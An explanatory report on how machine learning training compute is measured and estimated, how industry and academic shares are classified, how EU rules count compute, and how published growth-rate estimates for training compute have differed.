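# Training compute in industry and academic machine learning research: how it is measured and how the two have diverged

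## Training compute, and what counts as industry or academia

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning model, a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The training compute of the largest models has grown by many orders of magnitude since about 2012. University groups once produced much of the field's best-known work, but companies now train almost all of the largest models. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) uses the term "compute divide" for the resulting gap between large technology firms and universities outside the elite. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) uses it more broadly, for the difference in computing resources between industry and academic researchers. Most of the available data fit this broader sense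 better.

### Operations, chips and days

Nearly all the models in question are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. During training, the model produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The largest models repeat this for billions or trillions of examples. Every step consists of multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of these operations.

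Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The two abbreviations look so alike that writers often confuse them. The word "compute" is also ambiguous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, it can mean computing resources in general, the speed of a processor, or the chips themselves.

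Most training is done on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers designed them to draw images, which requires many small calculations at once. Neural networks require the same, as the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, explains in its primer on compute. The broader term "accelerator" also covers similar chips, such as Google's TPU. Nvidia's A100, for many years a standard GPU for this work, has a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP/s (312 TFLOP/s). At that speed, one A100 would perform about 2.7 × 10^19 operations in a day. Real training runs reach only part of that peak.

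Authors often report GPU-days instead of FLOP. A GPU-day is one GPU running for one day, so eight GPUs running for three hours also make one GPU-day. The unit is convenient but can be slightly misleading because it ignores the speed of the chip. Nvidia advertised the H100 as nine times faster for training than its predecessor, the A100. Even if the true figure is well below that, a GPU-day in a 2021 paper and one in a 2025 paper are different amounts of arithmetic. GPU time also differs from elapsed time, which the research group Epoch AI uses for training time in its database. Ten GPUs working for one hour count there as one hour of training time, although they used ten GPU-hours.

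### Pre-training, fine-tuning and use

Developers train a large model in phases. In pre-training, the model is trained on a very large and varied body of text, images or other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning then adapts the pre-trained model to a narrower purpose with far less data. Using the finished model to answer a question is called inference. The weights stay fixed during inference, and the compute it uses does not count as training compute.

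Pre-training can take far more compute than fine-tuning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an existing model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about seven GPU-hours, or 0.3 of a GPU-day. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. The resulting model beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Meta's pre-training of Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and adapt), took about 72,000 GPU-days on A100s. That is about 250,000 times as many GPU-days as the *s1* fine-tuning, though on slower chips.

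A university group could build a strong reasoning model for the price of a dinner because Alibaba had already pre-trained the model it started from, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the worked reasoning came from a Google model. Epoch AI defines a model's training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, and also records fine-tuning compute in a separate field. A small academic project can therefore have a large total that is almost entirely a company's compute, and a tiny figure for fine-tuning alone. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which one a chart shows.

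Training compute also does not capture a growing part of what makes recent models good. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training and from extra compute when a model is used. For example, when Muennighoff and colleagues forced the s1 model to reason for longer before answering, its score on a set of competition problems rose from 50% to 57% with no further training.

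### Orders of magnitude and doubling times

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand. Writers on compute state growth in orders of magnitude per year, as a yearly factor, or as a doubling time, and it helps to be able to move between them. If compute doubles every *d* months, it doubles 12/*d* times in a year, and therefore

factor per year = 2^(12/*d*).

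Training compute that doubles every six months grows 2^2, or 4, times a year. If it doubles every five months, it grows 2^2.4, or about 5.3, times a year. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips, predicts a doubling about every two years, or growth of only 1.4 times a year. In figures updated in November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) gives the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 in three equivalent forms: a doubling every 5.2 months, 5 times a year, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

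Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in compute over a decade. In ten years, a six-month doubling time multiplies compute by about a million and a five-month one by about 17 million, while Moore's law gives a factor of 32. Over a single year, the five-month doubling time gives only about 1.3 times as much growth as the six-month one.

### Why count compute at all?

Researchers measure training compute partly because they can. There is no good unit for the quality of a dataset or the talent of a team, but outsiders can often estimate the FLOP used to train a model from its size and data, or from the chips that trained it, even when the developer doesn't disclose the figure.

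As training compute rises, models' error falls along a fairly smooth curve, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the effect across 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on a broad exam called MMLU-Pro. Comparing models from the same period and the same developer or group of developers, they found that ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. By that estimate, a model that got half the questions right would get about 69% right with ten times the compute.

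Compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and peculiarities of the individual model explained more. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for the developer, the period and the compute, models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of each operation as models near the bottom. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but the evidence is thin because this figure comes from breaking down the scores of just two models, the best of the earliest period (77%) and the best of the latest (88%). Compute seems to predict who can reach the top much better than it predicts who can do interesting work below it.

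Training compute also leaves out the other things that research needs. Ahmed and Wahed treat research output as a function of knowledge, skills, materials, effort and equipment, which includes compute. Large companies also have plenty of the other inputs, with proprietary datasets and salaries that few universities can match. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 faculty members whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. When a company with more GPUs publishes more or collects more citations, the cause may be its GPUs, its people or its data, and a correlation with compute cannot separate them.

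### Whose paper is it?

Most studies classify research teams as industry or academic by the affiliations listed on their papers. An academic-only team lists only universities and similar institutions, an industry-only team lists only companies, and a collaboration lists both. The "other" category covers the rest, such as nonprofit institutes, hospitals and independent researchers.

Papers with both university and company affiliations are hard to classify, and they are common because many AI researchers hold both a university post and a company job. The s1 paper, for example, has ten authors, all of whom list Stanford University or the University of Washington. One of them, Muennighoff, also lists a start-up, Contextual AI. Three, including Muennighoff, also list the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. The last author, by custom the senior one, is at Stanford.

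Studies have used at least three rules that can classify a paper with both industry and academic authors differently. Ahmed and Wahed count a paper toward firms if at least one author has a firm affiliation, and toward universities if at least one has a university affiliation. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, classify a paper only by the senior author's first institution. Epoch AI calls a model a collaboration when at least 30% of the authors come from industry and at least 30% from academia.

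| Rule | Who applies it | Class of the s1 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Any author | Ahmed and Wahed | Both industry and academia |
| Senior author's first institution | Hao and colleagues | Academia |
| Share of authors, with a 30% threshold | Epoch AI | Academia (one author in ten has a company affiliation) |

These rules measure different things, and none of them is wrong. The any-author rule measures how often companies take part at all, so it gives industry the largest share. Ahmed and Wahed were aware of this problem and repeated their analysis with a weighted count. The senior-author rule assigns each paper to a single category, with none for collaborations. Using it, Hao and colleagues count 4,851 academic papers, 1,425 from industry and 239 others. Under this rule, a paper by nine Google employees and one professor would count as academic if the professor's name came last. Besiroglu and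 colleagues use two rules in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. They look for any industry co-author when they compare hardware, and use the fraction of industry authors when they study who releases code.

The method used to classify papers also affects the counts. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) searches paper headers for certain words, so a single paper can count as both industry and academic. Ahmed and Wahed also relied partly on words such as "inc", "ltd" and "gmbh" to find lesser-known companies. A start-up with a name like "Contextual AI", which contains none of these words, is counted only if a human checker spots it.

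Nonprofit and state-backed institutes are even harder to classify, because they are neither universities nor businesses and some of them have a lot of compute. Ai2 is a "nonprofit" in Epoch AI's scheme. If a coder had treated it as a company, three of the ten s1 authors (exactly 30%) would have had an industry affiliation, and the paper would have counted as a collaboration. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a government-sponsored Chinese laboratory. Besiroglu and colleagues discuss it among the producers of large models outside industry, and describe the funding and compute that such laboratories provide as unrivalled. Epoch AI's scheme has no government category, so a coder may label a BAAI model as academic or as "other". Either way, the model is weak evidence of how much compute an ordinary university department can afford.

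These choices can greatly change the academic counts, which are now very small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey that takes its model data from Epoch AI, counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which one was academic and two were "other". Notable models are those that Epoch AI flagged for performance, citations, use, cost or historical importance. The survey's ranking of organisations, however, lists four models for Tsinghua University alone. Presumably the ranking counts a model for every institution behind it, whereas the sector count puts each model in a single class. The survey does have a government category for research publications, and in China in 2024 government accounted for 25% of them and industry for 18%.

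Researchers have studied the compute divide in several ways. Model databases record who trained the best-known models and with how much compute. Conference papers sometimes report the hardware used, though often not how long it ran. Bibliometric studies count papers, topics and affiliations, which shows who takes part but measures compute only indirectly. Surveys of university researchers show which GPUs they can get, and timing trials measure how long those GPUs take to train a given model. Inventories of public clusters show what academics could use in principle. Company accounts cover the experiments and failed runs behind a published model. Formal models and forecasts address who will be able to afford the next generation of AI models.

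## How the training compute of a published model is estimated

Developers seldom state how many operations a training run took, so most figures in compute databases are outsiders' estimates. The developers' own figures are estimates too. According to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), nobody measures the speed of a training run in FLOP/s directly, and the ways of estimating it vary widely between papers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, describes the usual methods. Researchers can calculate the number of operations from the model's design and training data, or multiply the chips' running time by their speed. When neither is possible, they can make a rough estimate from the model's test scores.

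### Counting the operations

In a forward pass, a neural network turns an input into an output. Each connection multiplies its input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum, so the pass takes 2 FLOP per connection. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes twice as many because, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains, it calculates how the error depends on both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Together the two passes take 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per connection for every training example.

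In a language model the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through practically every connection once, and each connection has its own weight. This gives the most widely used formula in the field:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

A shortcut for estimating training compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights) and *D* is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. A model with a billion parameters and a trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train. The shortcut fails for many image networks because they apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. These networks have far more connections than parameters, so an estimator has to calculate their compute layer by layer.

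Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The idle experts do no arithmetic, so for these models *N* has to be the number of active parameters, those that a token passes through. If a model has 600 billion parameters and 40 billion of them are active, training it takes 240 billion FLOP per token. Using all 600 billion would overstate its compute by a factor of 15.

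The formula also leaves out some of the computation in attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others in the text. These comparisons involve no weights, so the computation they need depends on the length of the text. According to the Megatron-LM paper, they add a fraction *s*/(6*h*) to the other computation in a standard layer, where *s* is the number of tokens the model reads at once and *h* is the width of the layer. That is less than 3% for a layer 12,000 numbers wide and a text of 2,000 tokens, but more than 100% for a layer 1,000 wide and a text of 8,000 tokens.

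Epoch AI's worked example is the larger of the two translation models in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The model consists of an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Each has six layers, and each encoder–decoder pair of layers has three attention blocks and two feed-forward blocks. By Epoch AI's count, an attention block takes 2.6 million FLOP per token and a feed-forward block 17 million, which makes about 250 million for all six pairs. The output layer, which scores every entry in the vocabulary, adds 61 million. A forward pass therefore takes about 310 million FLOP per token, and the backward pass brings this to 930 million. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens, so the total is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. (Each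 step in fact used 25,000 tokens in each language. The count treats one of each as a single token, because source tokens go through the encoder and target tokens through the decoder.)

The model has 213 million parameters, so the shortcut gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion = 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly 40% more than the detailed count. The embedding layers may explain the difference, because they convert tokens into lists of numbers by looking them up in a table, which takes no multiplications. Epoch AI assigns 62 million parameters to two such layers, and leaving these out lowers the shortcut's estimate to 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP, very close to the detailed count.

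But the match seems to be a coincidence. The 2017 model shares one table between both embedding layers and the output layer, and the output layer does multiply by it, so there is nothing to leave out. The gap comes from the attention blocks. Epoch AI's example gives each block an input of 64 numbers, but the actual model uses 1,024. With that one correction, an attention block takes 8.5 million FLOP per token, and the detailed count rises to 9.3 × 10^18, within 3% of the shortcut. An error of this size hardly matters in a database that spans many orders of magnitude, but it shows that even specialists can easily get a layer-by-layer count wrong.

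### Chips, time and utilization

Where a paper reports the hardware, an estimator can multiply four numbers:

*C* = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI puts the typical utilization of large runs at 30–50%, so if a paper doesn't report it, a guess of 40% will usually be off by no more than a third.

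*Attention Is All You Need* effectively leaves utilization out of its compute estimate. Its figure of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the large model is 3.5 days on eight P100 GPUs multiplied by 9.5 TFLOP/s per GPU. This is 2.4 times what the shortcut gives. The paper describes 9.5 TFLOP/s as an estimate of sustained speed, but it is close to the P100's peak. A utilization of about 42% would make the two figures agree.

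Epoch AI's own example of the hardware method is ImageGPT, a 2020 model that generates pictures pixel by pixel in the way a language model generates text. OpenAI's *Image GPT* gives the training time of one version, iGPT-L, as roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 TFLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed this format, since a large company was training the model in 2020, and also assumed a utilization of 30%:

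2,500 GPU-days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Counting operations provides a check on this estimate. Chen, Radford and colleagues report 1.36 billion parameters and a million training steps of 128 images each in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*. The shortcut gives 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP for the version trained on 32 × 32 pixel images (1,024 tokens each) and 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP for the 48 × 48 version (2,304 tokens each). Attention adds another 11% and 25%, respectively. The hardware estimate is still roughly three to seven times as high as these totals.

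The number format is a likely cause of the difference. The V100 peaks at only about 16 TFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, and the same multiplication would then give about 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP, close to the count for the smaller images. Very low utilization could also explain the difference, as could a conversion from other hardware. Chen and colleagues mention 2,048 TPU cores, so the V100-days may not describe the machines they used. This case supports Epoch AI's preference for counting operations wherever a paper gives enough detail.

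### One recent model by both methods

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports unusually complete figures for a language model with 32 billion parameters from Ai2. The main phase of pre-training covered 5.5 trillion tokens. It took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and then 35 days on 1,024, for a total of about 977,000 GPU-hours. The reported utilization is 41%, in a 16-bit format for which the H100's peak speed is 989 TFLOP/s.

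| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 6 × 32 × 10^9 parameters × 5.5 × 10^12 tokens | 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Hardware | 40,700 GPU-days × 86,400 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.41 | 1.43 × 10^24 FLOP |

The hardware figure is 35% higher, mostly because the GPUs were not always running at full speed. At the reported 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, those GPU-days would have been enough for 6.9 trillion tokens. The run processed 5.5 trillion, so its average speed was 80% of the reported one, which accounts for a factor of 1.25. Ettinger and colleagues note that the durations include restarts after crashes and other engineering problems. They also measured speeds at the end of each phase, in some cases after improving the software during the run.

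The remaining factor of 1.08 is about what attention should add. Olmo 3 is trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens in this phase, although in three out of four layers each token attends to only 4,096. By the Megatron-LM arithmetic, attention at these lengths adds 7–10% to the shortcut's estimate. After both corrections, the two methods agree on about 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP, and the average utilization is nearer 33% than 41%.

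Few papers allow such a reconciliation. An outsider usually has only the calendar length of the run and a utilization figure from a period when it was going well, and multiplying the two overestimates the compute.

### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer discloses neither the design nor the hardware, Epoch AI can compare the model's scores with those of models whose compute it knows. For each benchmark, or standard test, it plots scores against training compute and fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. In its simplest form the curve is

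score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* log *C*))

where *a* and *b* are constants that make the curve fit the known models. Epoch AI then reads the curve backwards, from the new model's score to the compute at which the curve reaches that score. It repeats this for many benchmarks and checks whether the results hold up when it leaves some of the scores out. It can then combine the answer with any other evidence about the developer's computing resources.

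Small differences in scores produce large differences in estimated compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. On a curve with that slope, a model that scores 60% would appear to have used 3.3 times as much compute as one that scores 50%. The method is even less reliable near the top of the curve, where almost any amount of compute is compatible with a score close to the maximum.

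The method also relies on the new model being about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve. If its developer can get the same score with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times too high. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of the leading language models of 2024, it limited this problem by using only comparison models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies widely, so the choice of comparison models can change the estimate substantially.

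These estimates are unsuitable for studying how compute affects scores, because each compute figure was calculated from the model's score using the fitted curve. The model will therefore lie near the curve however much compute its developer really used. Including such models would make compute look like a better predictor of scores than it is, and would hide any developer that gets unusually good results from its chips. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these cases out, and advises them to do so.

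### How far off an estimate can be

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) labels each record "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, each label has represented a 90% confidence interval since June 2024, so the true value should lie within the label's stated factor of the estimate in nine cases out of ten.

| Grade | True value within a factor of | Typical basis | Gap to a "Confident" model that error alone would rarely produce |
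|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reports the compute, or everything needed except utilization | About 5 times |
| Likely | 10 | An important detail is ambiguous | About 13 times |
| Speculative | 31 | Credible ranges or secondhand reports stand in for missing details | About 37 times |

The last column is this report's own calculation, not Epoch AI's. It holds if the errors of the two estimates are independent and equally likely to be high or low on a logarithmic scale. Each interval is expressed in orders of magnitude, and the two are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For two Speculative models, this gives a factor of about 130.

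Epoch AI usually still classes an estimate as Confident when it has to guess a language model's utilization. Its estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is only Likely because the developers reported a week of training on one V100 but not the number format, which could change the answer by a factor of four. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is Speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time. Other Speculative estimates come from leaks, or from statements as vague as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

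A thousandfold difference in estimated compute between a university model and a company model can therefore be trusted whatever the grades. A tenfold difference can be trusted if both models are graded Confident, but could be an artefact if one is graded Speculative. The grades slightly understate the certainty of the compute estimates. Each grade reflects the most uncertain of three values, which are compute, number of parameters and dataset size, so a model with well-documented compute can get a poor grade because the size of its dataset is unclear.

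Averages and trends are more reliable than single estimates because independent errors tend to cancel out, but averaging does not remove errors that the estimates share. If a wrong assumption about the efficiency of closed models made every estimate for them three times too high, the average of a hundred estimates would also be three times too high.

### What belongs in the total

Two people can apply the same method correctly and get different estimates because they count different parts of the training. As the *s1* example showed, a total that includes the base model can be far larger than the compute used for fine-tuning alone. To distinguish fine-tuning from the base model's training, Epoch AI looks at how the developers describe the training, or at whether they clearly used a pre-trained model in a separate phase.

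In the European Union, training compute now helps determine a developer's legal duties. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose AI if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or certain kinds of images or video. At 10^25 FLOP, a model can be classed as having "systemic risk", which brings further duties. An annex to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to calculate training compute. Developers may use counting, the hardware method, or any other method they judge accurate to within 30%, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions. Both raw figures for Olmo 3 would meet the 30% standard, and both put the model well above the lower threshold and far below the higher one.

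For models below the systemic-risk class, only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts. To find out whether a model belongs in that class, developers have to add up its cumulative compute, which is broader:

| Activity | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Training of earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
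| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded data | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not required |
| Evaluations and safety testing | Not required |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Not required |
| Training a "parent" model from which the new model learns by distillation | Not required |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | Not required |
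| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | Not required |

After the main pre-training, Ettinger and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo 3 32B in parallel on 100 billion tokens each and averaged their weights. Under the Commission's rules, the compute for both copies counts toward the merged model's total. In distillation, a model learns from another model's output without taking any of its weights, so the total for *s1* excludes the training compute of the Google model that supplied its worked reasoning.

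**Synthetic data** is training material generated by another AI model or an earlier version of the same one. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because finding the 10 required it. But the same samples need not count if they are publicly accessible, because, according to the Commission, developers may not be able to tell public synthetic data from other public data. The total therefore depends partly on whether somebody has published a dataset, which doesn't affect how much compute was used to generate it.

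**Reinforcement learning.** In this form of fine-tuning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, which a program or another model scores, and training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Writing the attempts takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, since it needs only forward passes, and learning from the results takes the usual 6. An estimate based on pre-training tokens leaves out both. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That is about 4,700 GPU-days, or 12% of the GPU-days used in the main pre-training phase. The share in FLOP could be quite different, because writing text one token at a time tends to use a GPU less efficiently than pre-training does. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which seems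 to cover the attempts as well as the learning. As developers use more compute in this phase, the 6*ND* shortcut will understate their totals by more.

Whether an estimate includes failed runs can depend on the method. If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, the GPUs repeat some of the work. An estimate from GPU-hours includes the lost work, but one from the final number of tokens does not. Neither includes experiments before the final run unless the developer adds them. The compute for these experiments can be substantial even in a small project. For *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, the reported experiments took about 34,000 of the project's 51,000 GPU-hours.

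To save memory, some training programs discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. This adds almost another forward pass, so the total in the Megatron-LM paper is four times the compute of the forward pass instead of three. The hardware performs these extra operations, but neither Epoch AI's heuristic nor the Commission's total requires counting them. A developer's own figure can therefore be a third higher than an outsider's for the same run.

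**Number formats.** Epoch AI and the Commission both count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but an 8-bit multiplication needs much less computing hardware and energy than a 32-bit one. Developers have moved towards shorter formats, so some of the growth in counted FLOP comes from these less demanding, less precise operations. For old models that worked with whole numbers, Epoch AI counts integer operations instead. It also counts a combined multiply-and-add instruction as two operations, as chipmakers do when they state speeds. Someone who missed that convention in a paper would be off by a factor of two.

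The Commission's worked examples, which do not name the models, also show why parameter count is a poor substitute for training compute. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another, with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1.7 times as much and above the 10^23 threshold that the larger model falls below.

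### What frontier developers no longer disclose

These estimates work best when developers publish the inputs, and the companies with the largest models have mostly stopped publishing them. According to Stanford HAI, the developers of several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have not disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, but this plateau is misleading because the companies most likely to exceed that figure have stopped reporting. American developers have also not reported their training compute directly in recent years, so Stanford HAI cautions that it cannot fully confirm its finding that American models use more compute than Chinese ones.

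*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics on which companies were most secretive. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the 2025 edition used revised criteria and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But most of the companies in both editions also scored lower, with Mistral down 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. In 2024, several companies had revealed the FLOP and hardware behind their models for the first time. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave a compute figure that year (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025, even though it remained one of the three most transparent companies.

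If a company doesn't disclose a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, outsiders can't count the operations. If it also withholds the number of chips and the training time, they can use the hardware method only with leaks, press reports or guesses based on the size of the company's clusters. Otherwise they have to infer compute from test scores, which assumes that closed models are about as efficient as better-documented ones. Stanford HAI notes that training compute has continued to rise and that outsiders can estimate it independently of what companies report. There is little doubt about the upward trend, but the estimate for any single frontier model may be off by a factor of ten or more.

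Nearly all the uncertainty about the gap between industry and academia therefore comes from the industry side, because university groups and nonprofits such as Ai2 often publish enough for a Confident estimate. European law may not help outsiders much. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold, or when they know it will, but the Commission must protect their trade secrets, and the figures need not become public.

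## Model databases: how fast training compute has grown

Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. For notable models of all kinds, it has grown a little over fourfold a year since 2010. Earlier studies found growth of anywhere from 2 to almost 12 times a year. Most of this spread comes from differences in which models and years each study included, and little of it from errors in the compute estimates.

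### Fitting a growth rate

When compute grows by a constant factor every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of each model's estimated compute against its release date and fit the line

log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *b* × *t*

where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *t* is the date in years and *b* is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. The yearly growth factor is 10^*b*, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 / *b*, or about 3.6/*b*. A slope of 0.6 therefore means a doubling every six months.

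Individual models scatter widely around any such line. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that release date accounted for 70% of the variation in log compute among models from 2010 to early 2022. To measure the slope's uncertainty, they refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of their data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two. They estimated a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2. The interval accounts for sampling variation and errors in the compute estimates, but not for the choice of which models to include.

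### From 3.4 months to six

The first widely cited growth rate came from *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in 2018. They fitted a trend to 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made neural networks popular, was trained with about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which took less than a week on two gaming GPUs. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute. The fitted doubling time was 3.4 months, so compute grew 11.5-fold per year. Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

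Selecting the systems that use the most compute makes sense for tracking the top of the field, but it leaves out most other work. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero took about 20,000 times as much compute to train as the Transformer, which was published the same year, 2017. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years before 2012. It also suggested that governments consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of that research was becoming expensive.

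Training compute soon stopped doubling every 3.4 months. As Sevilla and colleagues recount, Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Comparing only these two record holders would suggest that growth had almost stopped.

Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also proposed a separate trend for "large-scale" models built by companies, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015. These models started with two to three orders of magnitude more training compute than the rest, but their compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

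The case for a separate trend is fairly weak. It rests on fewer than 20 models, which Sevilla and colleagues picked by eye. They then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced their selection, at 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute for a model's time. They acknowledge this and say they are not confident in the distinction.

Their data do explain OpenAI's result, though. For roughly the years that OpenAI covered, September 2012 to December 2017, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months. Adding the next four years lengthened it to 5.7 months. Oddly, the later years alone gave 4.5 months, so growth over the whole period looks slower than growth in either part.

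This can happen because the line for the early years ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the later years starts 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10^19. That drop makes a single line through all the data less steep. Leaving out the large-scale models shrinks the drop to a factor of five, so AlphaGo Zero and similar models seem to account for much of it. A study that ended with them, as OpenAI's did, was likely to find a very steep trend.

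### The top ten and the AlphaGo problem

The dataset behind the three-eras paper grew into Epoch AI's model database. In 2024, with three times as many compute estimates, Epoch AI dropped the large-scale category and defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out. This rule doesn't rely on judgement by eye, and a few extreme models affect it less. The table gives the main historical results in the same units.

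| Study | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 compute-intensive systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models | Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models | Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models only | 2016–2022 | 10.7 months | 2.2 times |
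| Epoch AI | All notable models | 2010 – May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1 times |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models | 2010 – May 2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3 times |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | June 2017 – May 2024 | 3.7 months | 9.5 times |
| Epoch AI | Top ten language models | Mid-2020 – May 2024 | 5.2 months | 5.0 times |

Epoch AI also tested whether a line with a bend fits the data better than a straight one. For notable models, the bend brought no reliable improvement. For frontier models, it fitted better in every resample, with growth slowing around 2018 to 4.2 times a year. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which that figure leaves out, lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3 times a year because they raise the starting point.

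Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which it considers unusual in machine learning. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, since reinforcement learning for language models also uses compute to generate training data.

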